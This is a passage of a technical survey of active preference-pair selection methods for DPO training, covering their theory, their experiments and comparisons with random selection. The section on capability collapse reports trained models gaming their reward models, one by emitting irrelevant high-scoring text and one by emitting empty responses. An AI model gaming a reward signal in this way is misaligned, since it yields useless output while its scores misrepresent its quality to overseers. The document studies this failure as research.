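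They tested AE-DPO with Llama-7B, training on 100,000 pairs with each method and keeping the best 32 pairs out of every 128. They compared it with uniform selection, further supervised training, and US-DPO, which picks the prompts whose responses vary most in log-probability. GPT-3.5 compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Late in training, AE-DPO had the highest win rates on both HH and SHP. Its lead over US-DPO suggests that it helps to consider whether the uncertainty affects the best response, although these results were also noisy and came from few seeds. Ji and colleagues also used stored labels in their comparison, so the method they tested was probably closer to AE-DPO than to AE-Borda-DPO.

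On *Jeopardy!*, only AE-DPO learned to abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, and the increase was modest. Ordinary DPO quickly learned not to abstain at all. When the model would have been right, no method abstained more than a couple of percent of the time.

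## How do gradient and optimal-design criteria select pairs?

AE-Borda-DPO's dropout intervals may not narrow as labels accumulate, and they don't show whether a pair resembles one the annotator has already judged. Optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics for choosing measurements in advance, handles both problems. Its basic quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how tightly a label would constrain the model's parameters. Optimal-design DPO computes it from the language model's last layer, and ActiveDPO computes a simpler version from gradients. Sharpe-ratio selection also starts with gradients, but its formula reduces to picking the pairs with the smallest implicit margins.

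### What one label teaches

Suppose first that the policy is log-linear, so that a response's probability is proportional to $\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta)$ with fixed features $\phi$. The Fisher information from one label is then

$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^\top, \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first response.

The matrix $zz^\top$ records the direction and size of the difference between the two responses. If both are equally polite, a label gives no information about the value of politeness. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, where the model assigns a 95% probability to one response being preferred. For the same feature difference, a label at margin 3 thus carries less than a fifth of the information of a label at margin 0. When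 predictions are well calibrated, $p(1-p)$ is exactly half the expected gradient weight, so both measures favour pairs with small margins.

Information also grows with the square of the feature difference. A pair at margin 3 is as informative as a pair at margin 0 if its feature difference is 2.35 times as large. But responses that differ more also tend to have larger margins. For a reward with a single feature of weight 1, and with beta set to 1, the margin equals the feature difference. A difference of 0.1 then gives information of 0.0025, a difference of 1 gives 0.20, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44 and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. The best pair in this example has an intermediate margin of 2.4, where the model gives the more likely winner a 92% chance.

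Language models have thousands of features, and differences in them can cancel out. If one answer is more accurate and the other much clearer, the margin between them may be near zero even though the responses are very different. By this measure, such pairs are the best to label. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend a similar compromise for separate reward models, which is to explore the space of representations while comparing responses with moderate reward differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead favours pairs with large predicted gaps in quality.

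### Why the second of two similar pairs adds little

The matrix $H$ is the sum of the information from each label, but two informative labels may provide the same information. D-optimal design therefore selects the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of $H$. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of parameters that still fit the labels, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.

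Finding the best set of several hundred pairs exactly would take far too long, so the usual method picks one pair at a time. Labelling a pair multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + v^\top H^{-1} v, \qquad v = \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;z$$

The greedy rule takes the pair with the largest $v^\top H^{-1}v$, adds $vv^\top$ to $H$ and repeats.

In an invented pool with two features, length and politeness, pairs A and B each contrast a long answer with a short one. B's answers also differ slightly in politeness. Pair C contrasts a polite answer with a blunt one of the same length. Before any pair is labeled, each diagonal entry of $H$ is 0.1, a small value that makes $H$ invertible.

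| Pair | $v$ | Factor before any labels | Factor after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0) | 11.0 | already chosen |
| B | (0.98, 0.10) | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 0.60) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A rule that scores each pair separately would select A and B for labeling, since they have the highest initial scores. The greedy rule selects A and C. The resulting ellipse of plausible parameters is about a third smaller than with A and B, even though C alone carries less information than B.

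As with APO, updating $H$ doesn't require the verdict, so a developer can assemble a varied batch before buying any labels.

### Optimal-design DPO

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimal design to DPO itself. Its method is called "optimal-design DPO" here because its original name, ADPO, is also the name of Ji and colleagues' threshold method.

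They treat the language model as a log-linear policy whose features come from its last hidden layer. The predicted preference is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(z^\top\theta - b)\big), \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The term $b$ is fixed for each pair, so the developer computes it only once. With labels arriving one at a time, a round goes like this:

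1. Fit $\theta$ to the labels so far by minimising the DPO loss.
2. Use the fit to compute $p$ and $v$ for the unlabelled pairs.
3. Choose the pair with the largest $v^\top H^{-1}v$.
4. Obtain the verdict and add $vv^\top$ to $H$.

After the last round, DPO trains the language model on the chosen pairs. If the developer starts $\theta$ at the reference policy, every $p$ is 0.5 in the first round, and the rule ranks pairs by their feature differences. The first choices are then informative, whereas APL's must be arbitrary.

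Refitting after every label would be slow, so in their experiments Kveton and colleagues refit only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and each time they search 256 random candidates instead of the whole pool. The estimate of $\theta$ therefore stays fixed between 2,048 and 4,096 labels, so a developer could choose all 2,048 of those pairs in advance and send them to a labelling firm as one order, a benefit that Kveton and colleagues don't mention.

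The practical version of APO, by Das and colleagues, leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, so it ranks a pair with a nearly certain outcome as high as an evenly matched pair with the same feature difference.

A second version, ADPO+, selects from data that already have labels. It fits $\theta$ once to all the labels and then chooses a subset with the same greedy rule. This can shorten training, but the developer has already paid for every label.

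### What its error bound leaves out

Unlike the dueling-bandit theorems, Kveton and colleagues' theorem covers a policy trained with the DPO loss, provided that the policy is log-linear. It compares the policy learned from $n$ selected pairs, $\hat\theta_n$, with the best log-linear DPO policy, $\theta_*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and ignoring other logarithms, the largest error in the log-odds of any pair in the pool is of order

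$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The error in the predicted probability is at most a quarter of the error in the log-odds.

Like the dueling-bandit bounds, this bound is too loose to be useful at realistic budgets. With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, $d/\sqrt n$ is 64, but the theorem assumes that $z$ and both parameter vectors have length at most 1, so the error can't exceed 2 when beta is 1.

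The proof also assumes that the pool is diverse enough. Each pair can receive only one label, so the most informative pair may already have been labelled. Kveton and colleagues assume that no pair in the pool, labelled or not, ever has more than $\kappa$ times the score of the pair the rule picks. They haven't derived an upper limit on $\kappa$. This $\kappa$ is unrelated to the slope constant in APO's bound.

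This assumption fails in the pool that Das and colleagues built to make random selection fail, where one odd prompt lies in a direction that no other prompt shares. After one label on the odd prompt, no unlabelled pair can provide much more information about that direction. The odd pair's score stays roughly constant while the common pairs' scores shrink, so $\kappa$ must grow in proportion to $n$ and the bound stops improving. The theorem therefore does not give a useful guarantee for very rare prompts, where the case for active selection is strongest.

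### Tests on images and on two language models

Kveton and colleagues first tested the method where its assumptions hold. They turned two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, into preference problems by treating one random class as good and all others as bad. Each problem had 65,536 pairs and 384 features. The preference labels were simulated, and labelling budgets ranged from 2,048 to 32,768 pairs. They compared the method with random selection, APO and APL's certainty rule.

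On CIFAR-10, the version for stored data needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the worst-case error of random selection with 32,768. However, it used all 65,536 labels to select those pairs, so the fourfold reduction is in training data, not labels. The version that requests labels as it goes was second best on worst-case error and never did worse than a baseline. With larger budgets, it also beat every baseline on average error and on the share of pairs ranked correctly. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

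The language-model tests used Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3, with the same three baselines. The pool had 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a preference dataset, with two responses each. ADPO+ had the lowest loss and the largest margins in favour of the preferred responses. For larger budgets, the version that requests labels was "among the best three methods" out of five, so a baseline may have done better. Accuracy showed no clear pattern. Kveton and colleagues suggest this is because many responses were of similar quality, so tiny changes in the model could reverse their order.

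These tests are weak evidence that active selection saves labels on language models. The largest plotted budget is about 4,096 pairs, or 82% of the pool, so any two selection rules must choose mostly the same data at that budget. The accuracy formula averages over all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training. The experiments also include no win rates for generated answers, and the main text doesn't state how many random seeds were used.

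### ActiveDPO: gradients as features

Using only the last layer ignores everything DPO changes in the layers below. *ActiveDPO*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, instead uses gradients with respect to the model's trainable parameters. Its feature vector for a pair is the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards:

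$$g = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

A DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along this vector, in a direction that depends on which response was preferred. For a log-linear policy, $g$ equals $\beta z$, so ActiveDPO extends the linear method to models whose features can change.

The uncertainty score is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} g\,g^\top$$

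The matrix $V$ has the same role as $H$. As printed, $V$ starts as the zero matrix, which has no inverse, so an implementation has to add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

One round of ActiveDPO has five steps:

1. The current model writes one or more pairs of responses to every prompt.
2. The developer computes and compresses the gradient of each response's implicit reward.
3. The rule takes the pair with the highest score, adds its $gg^\top$ to $V$, and repeats until the batch is full.
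4. The annotator judges the batch.
5. DPO updates the current model on the new labels.

Step 3 updates $V$ after every pick, so a near-duplicate of a chosen pair loses most of its score within the same batch. APL and the practical version of APO lack this protection. The formula also recomputes the gradients of previously labelled pairs with the current parameters, so $V$ doesn't become outdated the way APO's matrix can.

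### Making the gradients small enough

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so each response's gradient would have 7 billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *ActiveDPO* reduces this in two stages. It first computes gradients only for low-rank adapters, which have about 1–2% as many parameters as the full model, or 70 to 140 million. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to a fixed size, such as 8,192 entries.

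Each of the 8,192 numbers is a weighted sum of all the original entries, with random weights. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve the inner products between vectors. For vectors of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.01. With a small identity term added to $V$, the score depends on the gradients only through their inner products, although inverting the matrix can magnify small errors.

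Storage is then manageable, but scoring still takes a lot of computation. Suppose the pool has 10,000 prompts with one pair each and the developer labels 128 pairs per round. Scoring the pool takes 20,000 gradient computations, while one training pass over the new batch takes 256. APL's certainty rule scores pairs without computing gradients.

The method also rescales gradients to a norm of 1. *ActiveDPO* cites earlier work in which longer training examples had smaller gradients, and warns that the raw score would therefore favour short answers. APL has the opposite bias, towards long answers. However, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its gradient need not shrink as the response gets longer.

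If the developer rescales each response's gradient to length 1, the difference between the gradients of two nearly identical answers is still small, so the pair scores low. Rescaling the difference itself would make it as long for two answers that differ by a comma as for an answer and a refusal. The description fits the first option better.

### Lopsided pairs and the wide-network proof

ActiveDPO's score does not include the factor $p(1-p)$, which at a margin of 6 is about a hundredth of its value at $p = 1/2$. The label for such a pair is almost certain in advance, but ActiveDPO still gives the pair its full score and, after labelling, treats its gradient direction as thoroughly explored.

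One reason to leave the factor out is that $p$ comes from the implicit reward, which can rank a pair in the wrong order by a large margin. Optimal-design DPO would pass over such a pair because its label looks predictable. ActiveDPO could still select it if its gradient difference were unusual enough.

The theory comes from *Neural Dueling Bandits* and applies to a sufficiently wide, fully connected network that outputs the reward. If DPO trains this network with an additional penalty, then with high probability the error in the estimated reward difference is at most a constant times the uncertainty score, plus a small remainder. Pairs with low scores therefore have accurate estimated reward differences.

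The result does not show that choosing the highest-scoring pairs produces a better policy than choosing pairs at random. It also assumes that a network outputs the implicit reward directly, whereas DPO computes it from token probabilities that must sum to one. *ActiveDPO* argues that the conclusion extends to transformers, but the theorem does not cover them.

*ActiveDPO* reports that its method consistently outperformed existing ones across several language models and real preference datasets, as measured by win rate and reward score. It also argues from its experiments that heuristic rules, including APL, do not perform reliably across tasks and models. The method regenerates every response in every round, so a fair baseline would need to do the same.

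### Sharpe-ratio selection: two possible gradients

In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that each pair has two possible gradients, one for each verdict. They argue that choosing pairs by the expected size of the gradient has a drawback. When one response is gibberish, the gradient would be huge if the annotator preferred it, but that almost never happens.

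They therefore borrow the Sharpe ratio from finance, where it is an investment's expected return divided by its volatility. Here it is the expected size of the gradient divided by its standard deviation over the two possible verdicts. The basic method, SHARP, assigns each verdict a probability of 50%, and a variant, W-SHARP, calculates the probabilities from the implicit reward.

The calculation is short. If the annotator prefers the first response, the gradient's size is proportional to $1-p$, and otherwise to $p$. Both sizes contain the same factor, the length of the difference between the two log-probability gradients. That factor cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to compute a gradient. Belakaria and colleagues present this as the step that makes the method affordable. Written in terms of $p$, their two formulas become

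$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p-1|}$$

| Implicit margin | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.47 |

Both scores fall steadily as the implicit margin grows, so the two variants rank pairs in the same order, starting with the smallest margin. APL's certainty rule ranks them in the opposite order. ADPO chooses similar pairs to label, but it also uses pseudo-labels, which these variants do not.

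Both variants cancel the length of the gradient difference, which would distinguish two very different answers from two near-copies. Like ADPO, they therefore send near-identical answers to the annotator. Their first batch is also arbitrary, because both formulas divide by zero when every margin is zero.

### The Sharpe-ratio experiments

Belakaria and colleagues ran six experiments, training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on both HH and SHP. At each step they scored 384 pairs, labelled the top 64 and took one gradient step. They used 28,672 training pairs in total, less than 18% of those available. They compared their method only with standard DPO, which amounts to random selection with the same budget, and not with APL. Their plots show standard errors, but they do not state the number of random seeds.

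GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the datasets, judging each pair in both orders. Belakaria and colleagues report that both variants consistently beat standard DPO, by up to 5% in win rate. They measured win rates every 4,096 training pairs, which gave seven checkpoints in each of six experiments. Across the two variants, the 5% gain is the largest of 84 differences, so it likely overstates the typical gain.

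SHARP and W-SHARP performed similarly, which Belakaria and colleagues take to mean that the implicit reward adds little as a prior. A simpler explanation, which follows from the algebra, is that both methods choose the same 64 pairs when given the same model and the same 384 candidates, apart from ties and rounding. Any gap between their curves must therefore come from randomness in training or evaluation, and a lead over standard DPO means little unless it is clearly larger than that gap.

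### Is D-optimality the right target?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical design criteria optimize the wrong quantity. D-optimal design shrinks the whole ellipsoid of plausible parameters, and the related G-optimal design shrinks the widest confidence interval. Both depend on how wide the intervals are but not on where they lie, even though a learner only needs the sign of the reward difference to know which response is better.

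One proposal is to label the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, measured as the half-width of the pair's interval minus its estimated margin. This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. In the example below, the selection rules pick different pairs, or the same pair for different reasons.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
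| First | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

G-optimal design would label the first pair because it has the widest interval, and APL would pick it because of its large margin, although there is little doubt about which response is better. Sharpe-ratio selection would pick the third, where earlier labels have shown that the responses are nearly equal. Zhao and Jun's rule would pick the second, whose order is still in doubt and whose interval is fairly wide.

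A theorem shows how large the waste can be when there are $d$ pairs, each depending on a separate feature. The true reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule based on width alone spreads its labels evenly until it has identified the better response in the hardest pair, which takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. Zhao and Jun's rule identifies the better responses in the easy pairs and then concentrates its labels on the hard one, which takes about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

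The criticism applies fully to APO's practical version and to ActiveDPO, because neither score depends on the margin. It applies less to optimal-design DPO, where $p(1-p)$ lowers the score of pairs with large estimated margins. But that factor doesn't measure whether a preference is settled. If the estimated margin is 0.3 and its interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4, it is clear which response is preferred, yet $p(1-p)$ is almost at its maximum.

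Beta determines whether a learner needs only the order of two responses or also the size of their reward difference. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward higher by 3. With beta at 1, the ideal policy gives the better response 95% of their combined probability. A learner that estimates the difference as 2 gets the order right, but its policy gives the better response only 88%, which reduces average reward by about 0.22. Mistaking a difference of 1 for a tie reduces it by nearly the same amount, 0.23. With beta at 0.1, the first error has almost no effect on average reward, while the second reduces it by 0.5. Zhao and Jun's target therefore suits DPO with a low beta, but at a high beta the width of an interval still matters after the order is settled.

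### How much of the optimality result is usable

Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for a more complicated algorithm than this greedy rule. The algorithm divides the labels among the pairs to minimise the largest ratio of interval width to true margin, and it drops pairs from that calculation once their order is clear. If no reward difference exceeds 3, the leading term in the number of labels is within a factor of about 2.8 of a theoretical lower limit, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor rises to 19 for differences of up to 5 and to about 2,750 for differences of up to 10.

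The total includes other terms, and one of them makes the algorithm impractical for language models. That term comes from an initial warm-up phase, whose length grows with the square of the number of features. For 4,096 features, the formula as printed gives more than 20 billion labels, before multiplying by a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also has to collect a second set of labels for the pairs it chose, because its confidence interval is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels in the data.

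The greedy rule avoids the warm-up and the second set of verdicts, but it uses the same interval on pairs it chose adaptively. Its advantage is proven only for the example with separate features. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms outperformed existing baselines on real and synthetic preference data, in reward-model accuracy and in choosing the best of several answers. They leave open how a better reward model affects the aligned language model.

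Near-ties are difficult for both algorithms, as they are for APPO, because the number of labels can grow with the inverse square of the smallest margin. No number of labels would settle an exact tie, and the greedy rule would select the tied pair again whenever its interval overlapped zero the most.

### From linear models to transformers

The table separates the theorems from the assumptions a developer has to add when training a language model.

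| Method | Proved | Assumed for a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-design DPO | Bound on log-odds errors for log-linear DPO policies and a diverse pool | The whole response behaves as if only a linear last layer were changing |
| ActiveDPO | Bound on reward-difference errors for a very wide, fully connected network | Compressed adapter gradients measure the same uncertainty |
| Sharpe-ratio selection | No guarantee about the trained policy | Labels on close contests are worth more |
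| Remaining uncertainty | Large saving over a width-only rule in one linear example | The implicit margin has a usable confidence interval |

The log-linear assumption would fail even if training changed only the last layer. A transformer normalises its probabilities at every token. After the two responses diverge, their normalising terms depend on different preceding text, so the terms no longer cancel between the two responses.

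A developer can check whether the gradient approximation is good enough. If it is, one small DPO step on pair $i$ should change the reward difference of another pair $j$ by an amount proportional to $g_i^\top g_j$. The developer can take such a step for each of a few dozen labelled pairs, measure the changes on a few hundred others, and compare them with the predictions. A weak correlation would mean that $V$ does not measure what the model has learned. A strong correlation after one step but a weak one after a full round of training would suggest that the batch is too large.

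If the approximation holds, a developer could also combine ActiveDPO's score with Zhao and Jun's rule by selecting the largest value of

$$c\,\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g} \;-\; \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

The first term is high for pairs unlike those already labelled, and the second lowers the score of pairs whose order seems clear. No theorem gives a suitable $c$ for a transformer. If $c$ is very large, the rule is the same as ActiveDPO's, and if it is zero, the rule picks the pairs with the smallest margins, as Sharpe-ratio selection does.

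## Does active selection beat random selection on recent open models?

Judging by comparisons published in 2026, active selection mostly does not beat random selection on recent open models. Active Preference Learning (APL), which gained up to 6 points of win rate on two small models in 2024, lost to random selection more often than it won when Oh and colleagues tried it on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. ActiveDPO rarely beat random selection in a separate test on three models. Two newer rules beat random selection, but both used additional models to predict the annotator's choice.

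### The April 2026 comparison

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first gave each model one pass of supervised training on preferred responses, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO. They used 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's HH conversations, and general instructions from UltraFeedback.

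The version of APL tested is the 2024 hybrid, which selects by entropy and then by large implicit margins. Random selection also used fresh responses from the current policy, with the same number of labels and training steps, so the baseline was not handicapped in the usual ways.

All the annotators were models. DeBERTa is a weak reward model that the researchers included to provoke failures, Skywork is a strong one with 8 billion parameters, and Beaver is a 7-billion-parameter model that they describe as safety-aligned. The others were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Whichever model supplied the labels also judged the trained policy's answers against the starting model's, so a win rate of 0.50 means no improvement.

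To check the win rates, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran 27 combinations of task, annotator and model, with three random seeds for each selection rule.

### Win rates

APL had the higher mean win rate in 10 of the 27 combinations: six of twelve on harmlessness, one of six on helpfulness and three of nine on UltraFeedback. It never led when a GPT-5 model was the annotator. The table gives those six results, with benchmark changes in percentage points.

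| Task | Model | Annotator | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 0.855 | 0.785 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 0.685 | 0.651 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
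| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.581 | 0.516 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 0.534 | 0.491 | +0.31 | −0.04 |

With GPT-5 as both annotator and judge, APL's win rate against the model from before preference training was 0.490, slightly below even, so training on the labels produced no improvement. Random selection with the same number of labels reached 0.547.

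Oh and colleagues summarise their results as negligible improvements from APL, which understates how poorly it did in these comparisons. The 19-point deficit for Qwen3-1.7B is about twenty times its standard error, and the 6-point deficit with GPT-5 is about eleven times. Three seeds give only a rough standard error, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be noise. The benchmark changes in these six combinations are small. APL had better benchmark scores in all three harmlessness combinations, so a developer might accept a lower win rate there in exchange for the slight improvement.

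### How a broken model can win

Capability collapse is a large loss of general ability during preference training. Win rates alone can hide it in experiments like these, because they can keep rising while it happens. With random selection, Qwen3-1.7B trained for harmlessness on labels from DeBERTa won 98% of comparisons but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy. With APL, it won 97% and lost 2.1 points.

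Some answers from collapsed models have nothing to do with the question. When a user asked what naphthalene does, a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained on DeBERTa's labels replied that an election had not been rigged. The policy had produced text that DeBERTa scored highly, and DPO kept making such text more likely.

Gemma-2B found a simpler solution under Beaver, which was to say nothing. The researchers checked 16 of its responses at several points in training:

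| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not given |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not given |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not given |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same release of Beaver to score helpfulness, and a companion model to score harm. If Beaver is read as a helpfulness model, scoring an empty string above real answers was an error. The same ranking could be reasonable for a safety model when the request is harmful.

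The benchmarks may not reveal this failure either. The study's accuracy measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers without having it write anything, so a policy that had learned to stop immediately could still rank the options correctly. Counting empty responses is an easy extra test, and worth doing for anyone running online DPO against a reward model.

### Whether APL made training more stable

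Oh and colleagues think APL's one niche is preventing collapse in fragile settings, based mainly on Gemma-2B on harmlessness. To help readers judge this claim, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the benchmark change for every combination in which it varied wildly between seeds under at least one rule.

| Task | Annotator | Model | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, APL |
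|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
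| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

The large standard deviations mostly come from a single outlying run in each case. For example, three runs would give a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90 if two of them hardly changed and the third lost about 28 points. Most of the other unstable results fit the same pattern.

On harmlessness, collapse happened in three combinations with random selection and in none with APL. On UltraFeedback, it happened in three combinations with each method. The totals are six for random selection and three for APL, and chance could easily produce that difference if each case is about one broken run out of 81 per rule. The researchers also write that the benefit shrinks with stronger models, but on harmlessness with DeBERTa it was almost as large for Llama-3.2-3B as for Gemma-2B. Skywork, a strong open reward model, was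 the annotator in three of the seven cases, so a better reward model does not guarantee that collapse is avoided.

These broken runs also explain most of APL's wins. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on harmlessness with DeBERTa, where the win rate over three runs averaged 0.965 for APL and 0.737 for random selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 0.387, so one of its runs must have had a win rate near 0.29. The other two probably did about as well as APL's.

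Six of APL's ten leads are in this table, and the other four were at most 2 points. Without the seven unstable combinations, random selection had the higher win rate in 16 of 20, with an average lead of almost 6 points. Excluding those combinations is unfair to both rules, because a developer has to deal with collapsed runs. But when training worked, APL usually produced the weaker policy.

### Strong models, rich pools and other explanations

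Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. First, modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mostly adjusts their style, and almost any reasonable sample of pairs can teach that. Second, the current policy writes the candidate responses, so nearly every pair in the pool concerns text the policy produces. A random sample is therefore already informative, and active selection adds little.

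Both ideas are plausible, but the study tests neither. Testing them would take a weaker model trained in the same way, or the same model choosing from a stored pool of older responses. Neither idea explains why APL often did worse than random selection, because if all pairs are about equally useful, a selected batch should do as well as a random one.

Pairs with large margins may be less useful to label. If the policy is usually right about them, most labels in APL's batches would change it very little, and the few that contradicted it would dominate each update. Some of those few would be the annotator's mistakes. Oh and colleagues don't report how often the annotator contradicted the policy, so nobody knows whether the newer models made as many confident errors as Muldrew and colleagues found in 2024.

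The training procedures also differ a lot. The 2024 method restarted from the original model in every round, while the 2026 runs continue from one batch to the next, make four updates per pair and train only low-rank adapters. A skewed batch could do more damage in such a run because later training never returns to the earlier labels. But certainty also beat random selection in the small 2024 online test on film reviews, so the lack of restarts is unlikely to be the full explanation.

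The difference in budget matters more. The largest budget in 2024 was 768 labels, while the 2026 study used an estimated 10,000. The study does not state a total, but it ran 625 training steps with 64 pairs each and used each pair for four updates, which implies 10,000 labels. This matches the 10,000 examples in each dataset.

APL's lead on film reviews was already shrinking at that size. By 10,000 labels, random selection could have caught up, and a comparison of finished models would miss any early advantage. The final win rates therefore don't show whether APL would help a developer who can afford only 500 labels. A large budget doesn't explain why APL finished behind, however.

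The labelling budget was also about as large as the pool of prompts, so random selection could label each prompt roughly once. APL had to either skip some prompts and label others several times, or label nearly all of them, in which case it chose little more than the order. It isn't clear how strict the selection was, because the study doesn't report how many candidate responses each prompt had or how many prompts competed for each batch. By comparison, the hybrid in 2024 labelled one in 64 of the posts it drew.

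Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which they list as a limitation. Their results provide no direct evidence about labelling small margins, dropout intervals or gradient coverage. They also leave open how the rule performs on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### ActiveDPO and APO against the same baseline

Vu and colleagues used random selection, ActiveDPO and APO as baselines for their own method. They had no particular stake in how these baselines ranked against one another, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than one by a method's inventors. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B over six rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each method could choose 300 of them to label.

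Each label in this study covers one objective, so a pair in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, can have one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The study uses four objectives for UltraFeedback and five for HelpSteer.

Random selection had a higher average reward than ActiveDPO in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and tied with it in one. It had a higher average reward than APO in five. But most of the differences on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer are tiny, possibly because of how the experiment generated its labels.

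The simulated annotator prefers a response with a probability equal to the logistic function of the difference in reward-model scores. On these two datasets, the scores run roughly from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a response saying that neither a banana nor a cabbage is clothing scores 0.81 for following instructions, while one saying that a banana is clothing scores 0.16. With a difference of 0.65, the annotator has only a 66% chance of preferring the correct response. Most pairs would have closer scores, so their labels would be nearly random and no selection rule could gain much from them. If the code follows the description, we can learn very little from these six combinations about whether active selection beats random selection.

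The reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF use a much wider scale, so good answers win reliably. The table gives the results on that dataset, with GPT-4o judging the win rates against the initial policy. OGC-DPO is the new method.

| Model | Measure | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Average reward | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Win rate | 65.9% | 41.1% | 55.4% | 70.0% |
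| Llama-3.2-3B | Average reward | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 66.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Average reward | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Win rate | 58.7% | 57.6% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

ActiveDPO made Qwen3.5-9B worse than it was at the start, according to GPT-4o, despite the consistent gains that its inventors had reported.

Random selection may have won partly because its labels covered more text. ActiveDPO and APO acquired labels for both objectives on every pair they chose, so 300 labels covered only 150 pairs, while random selection spread its labels over nearly 300. The reported spread comes from repeated evaluation rather than repeated training, so a second training run might well change the smaller gaps.

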